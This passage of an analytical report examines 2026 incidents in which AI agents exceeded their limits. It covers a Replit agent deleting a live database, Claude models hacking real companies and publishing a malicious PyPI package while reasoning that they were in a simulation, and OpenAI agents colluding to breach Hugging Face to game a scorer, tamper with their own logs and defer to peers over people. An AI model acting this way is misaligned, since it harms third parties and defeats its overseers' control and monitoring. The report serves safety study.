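- Did the system know that the action was unwanted? If it did, Shah and colleagues would call the harm misalignment, and otherwise a mistake.
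- Would more competence have prevented the action?
- Would asking a human first have prevented it?
- Could anyone undo the harm?

### Deleted data

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted an entrepreneur's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he restored it. When he asked for an explanation, the agent said it had panicked. This is weak evidence about its motives, because a language model will usually produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not the explanation is true.

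Early in 2026 a researcher asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to delete, and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without asking and continued after she told it to stop, until she got to the computer it was running on. By her account, her inbox was so large that the agent's software condensed the earlier conversation to save space and dropped her instruction to wait. That would explain why the agent didn't ask, but it explains less well why the agent continued after she objected. An agent that is partway through a batch of commands, however, may not read new messages until it has finished.

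Both owners had asked their agents in advance to defer to them, and at least in the second case, the agent seems to have lost the request. A restriction outside the model, such as software that blocks any deletion without the owner's password, would have worked regardless of the agent's memory or goals.

Much more is known about a deletion that happened during Anthropic's security tests, because researchers could re-run the model and vary what it saw.

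### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests meant that they did. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were out of bounds. Three models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

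In four separate runs of an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to share a name with the fictional one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the test machine could reach it. It almost never checked whether it had permission, but when Anthropic later re-ran parts of these attempts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.

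An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the entire internet, and broke into a company's systems. When it later realised the target was real, it stopped at once. Anthropic's July report treated this as encouraging because the model was the newest of the three. But when researchers re-ran the model from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so its stopping may have been luck.

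The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

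In July Anthropic accepted this at face value. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because the models had believed what they were told. It has since withdrawn that judgement, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude said it believed. Several findings changed its mind:

- Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system.
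- When researchers edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it behaved much the same. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- The model noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated.
- It was readier to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.

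Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The finding about fresh copies matters most for the question of competence, because it shows that Mythos 5 was able to interpret the evidence correctly but did not do so during the attack. By Shah and colleagues' broad test of knowledge, this was probably misalignment, since the system had access to the reason to stop throughout.

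A fourth incident, from January 2026, became known in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't studied this incident in as much depth as the others, but it appeared no more severe in a preliminary assessment.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must attack software through one specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, and many of the tasks are probably impossible. Tens of thousands of agents worked on them at the same time, each supposedly alone.

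METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and that about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. An unreleased research model drove roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol drove the rest. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

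Most of the agents were trying to cheat. They had already worked out the answers they were supposed to find, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how this scorer worked. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack:

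| Reason given for joining (an agent could give several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Contrary to what the agents believed, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had found their answers, so they could have submitted them days earlier and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) observes that what they did instead did not improve their scores. More competent agents might therefore not have attacked Hugging Face, but only because they could have cheated successfully without doing so.

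METR's evidence shows that many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One agent acknowledged this in its reasoning and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts early reports suggesting that the agents hadn't known they were doing anything wrong, such as Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that they might not even have considered the work cheating.

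Such doubts rarely changed what agents did, though a few agents refused to take part. One declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the other agents for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access, then dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person. These agents evidently had some idea of what people would object to, but they applied it to sending an email and not to breaking into a company.

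The agents also deferred to each other rather than to people. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that it shouldn't. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. In about 1,300 records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some of them reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that there was nobody to tell. A disposition to ask first therefore offers little protection unless the system also knows whose permission counts and can reach that person.

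### Four questions, six cases

| Case | Did it know the action was unwanted? | Would more competence have prevented it? | Would asking a human have prevented it? | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent | It had an instruction to change nothing | Probably | Yes | Yes, the owner restored the data |
| The inbox agent | Perhaps not at first, but its owner then told it to stop | Probably, if it had kept her instruction | Yes | Unclear |
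| Claude Opus 4.7 | It knew the company was real and assumed it had permission | Probably, through better judgement | Yes | Not entirely, since it had copied user data |
| Anthropic's research model | Not until late in the run, when it stopped | Probably | Yes | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It had strong evidence but claimed to be in a simulation | Doubtful, since it already had the ability to read the evidence | Yes | Partly. PyPI removed the package, but 15 systems had run it |
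| OpenAI's agents | Many said so | Perhaps the attack, but not the cheating | Yes | Partly. Hugging Face cut off access, but agents had copied private data |

Asking a human would probably have prevented every one of these incidents, which supports Shah's hope that well-motivated systems would avoid disaster by deferring to people. But in the Anthropic runs, no human took part in the 10 to 34 hours of work that followed the first instruction, so the models had nobody to ask. The version of Opus 4.6 that tried to abort its task was also unable to do so. OpenAI has since begun training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

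### How often it happens

These accounts describe what happened but not how likely it was. In its first review, Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor measure of the models' tendencies because it includes runs in which the model never had the same opportunity. To estimate those tendencies, researchers need to put a model in a similar situation many times.

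Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which completing the task required going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Both newer models always stated beforehand, correctly, that the environment was simulated. A model that would never attack a real company might reasonably attack a simulated one, but a model that reasons as Mythos 5 did would also say that a real environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how worrying the 30% is.

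OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the ordinary ChatGPT product. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of runs without them would misbehave in fewer than 0.2% with them. This is a large improvement for users, but it also shows that a test in one setting reveals little about how a model behaves in another. Dubiński and colleagues' models likewise looked well behaved until something in the prompt resembled their bad training data.

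The Hugging Face records show what agents did once others were already misbehaving. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. The board was an unauthorised channel devoted mostly to cheating, so the figure can't be applied to agents in general. But it suggests that agents strongly influence each other. Thousands of copies of a model are a much weaker check on one another if most of them follow the first few that break the rules.

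METR also looked for attempts at concealment. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% did alter it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Agents very rarely reasoned about hiding anything from humans, although a few disguised their activity on Hugging Face with harmless-looking descriptions.

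### Whose failure was it?

The simplest explanation is that the companies were at fault. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures. OpenAI had warnings, too. An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and on 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

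Proper isolation would have prevented the harm in each of these tests, whatever the models were trying to do, so we can't infer the models' motives from the operators' errors. Anthropic makes a similar point when it says that Claude should behave appropriately even when other safeguards fail.

Badly specified tasks explain more. Opus 4.7 had no list of permitted targets, and it became more cautious when researchers added evidence about authorisation. The impossible tasks also mattered, since 93% of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. If an agent gets credit only for success and has no acceptable way to say that a task can't be done, it has a reason to look for other ways to get credit. But ExploitGym's instructions did require agents to use only the specified weakness, and the agents discussed this rule at length while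 trying to get round it.

The fault may instead lie in how training scored the models. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. This would be goal misspecification. OpenAI traces the message boards to a different cause. It had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone, which looks more like goal misgeneralisation.

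Poor judgement played a part in every incident. The agents were wrong about the scorer, the research model was wrong about the internet, and Opus 4.7 was wrong about its permission. But honest error is an incomplete explanation, at least for the Anthropic models, because their mistakes about their surroundings mostly favoured continuing with the task. If the models were simply bad at judging their surroundings, their mistakes would probably have favoured stopping about as often. The pattern therefore raises doubts about the models' goals, even if they sincerely believed each mistaken conclusion.

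Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It found examples in training, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them. Adding more alignment training reduced the bias. The bias also weakens one argument for putting motivation first, that a well-meaning system will report its own defects, because a model that has reasoned its way to a false belief can mislead an overseer as effectively as one that is lying. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

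There is less evidence of the motive that most worries Christiano, a lasting aim that a system pursues against its operator. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents are harder to classify, because some of them gave up their own chance of success to run experiments that could only help others. One such agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Neither OpenAI nor the test had given them the goal of helping other agents. But many of these agents believed they had already been disqualified, which would make the sacrifice small. A system trained to cooperate might also do the same without any lasting loyalty to other agents.

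The available evidence doesn't decide between these explanations. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour, as Anthropic learned from its July report. METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face records, some of which came from copies of the same model. It found that the analysis tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under study. METR also couldn't run new experiments on the research model, and how training had produced the behaviour was outside the agreed scope. According to The Decoder, METR has argued elsewhere that a full inquiry should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. That could take weeks or months. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, initially for eight weeks.

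Two conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. First, ignorance doesn't fully explain the worst cases, since Mythos 5 had the evidence and OpenAI's agents described what was wrong with their own conduct. Second, making such models more capable without changing what they are disposed to do could easily have made matters worse. An agent that reasons towards whatever lets it finish its task would get better at finding ways to finish it and at justifying them.

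### Incidents that nobody reports

Outsiders learn about incidents only when someone detects and discloses them. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first two organisations it was able to reach hadn't noticed that Claude had been in their systems. Anthropic's first search also missed the January incident. A later search covered about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The published cases leave out any incidents at companies that haven't looked or haven't disclosed what they found, so nobody can work out an industry-wide rate from them.

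The settings were also unusual, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told to carry out cyberattacks and lacked the safeguards that their developers add to released products. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, because it had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Other gaps like this probably remain.

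All of these incidents ended, some without human intervention. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it reviewed old records. By then the research model had stopped by itself, and PyPI's automated security systems had removed the malicious package. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and had gained full control of a research cluster by the time OpenAI's security team caught them on 19 July. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine, so it is unclear how far they would have got if they had kept running.

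Far more capable systems might fail less often, because they would see sooner that a task is impossible or a target is real. When they did fail, they might leave less evidence. The agents in these incidents wrote down their doubts and plans in words that investigators could later read, and most didn't try to hide them from people. Current incidents can show how systems with these habits fail, but not what a system would do if it had reason to hide its plans and was able to.
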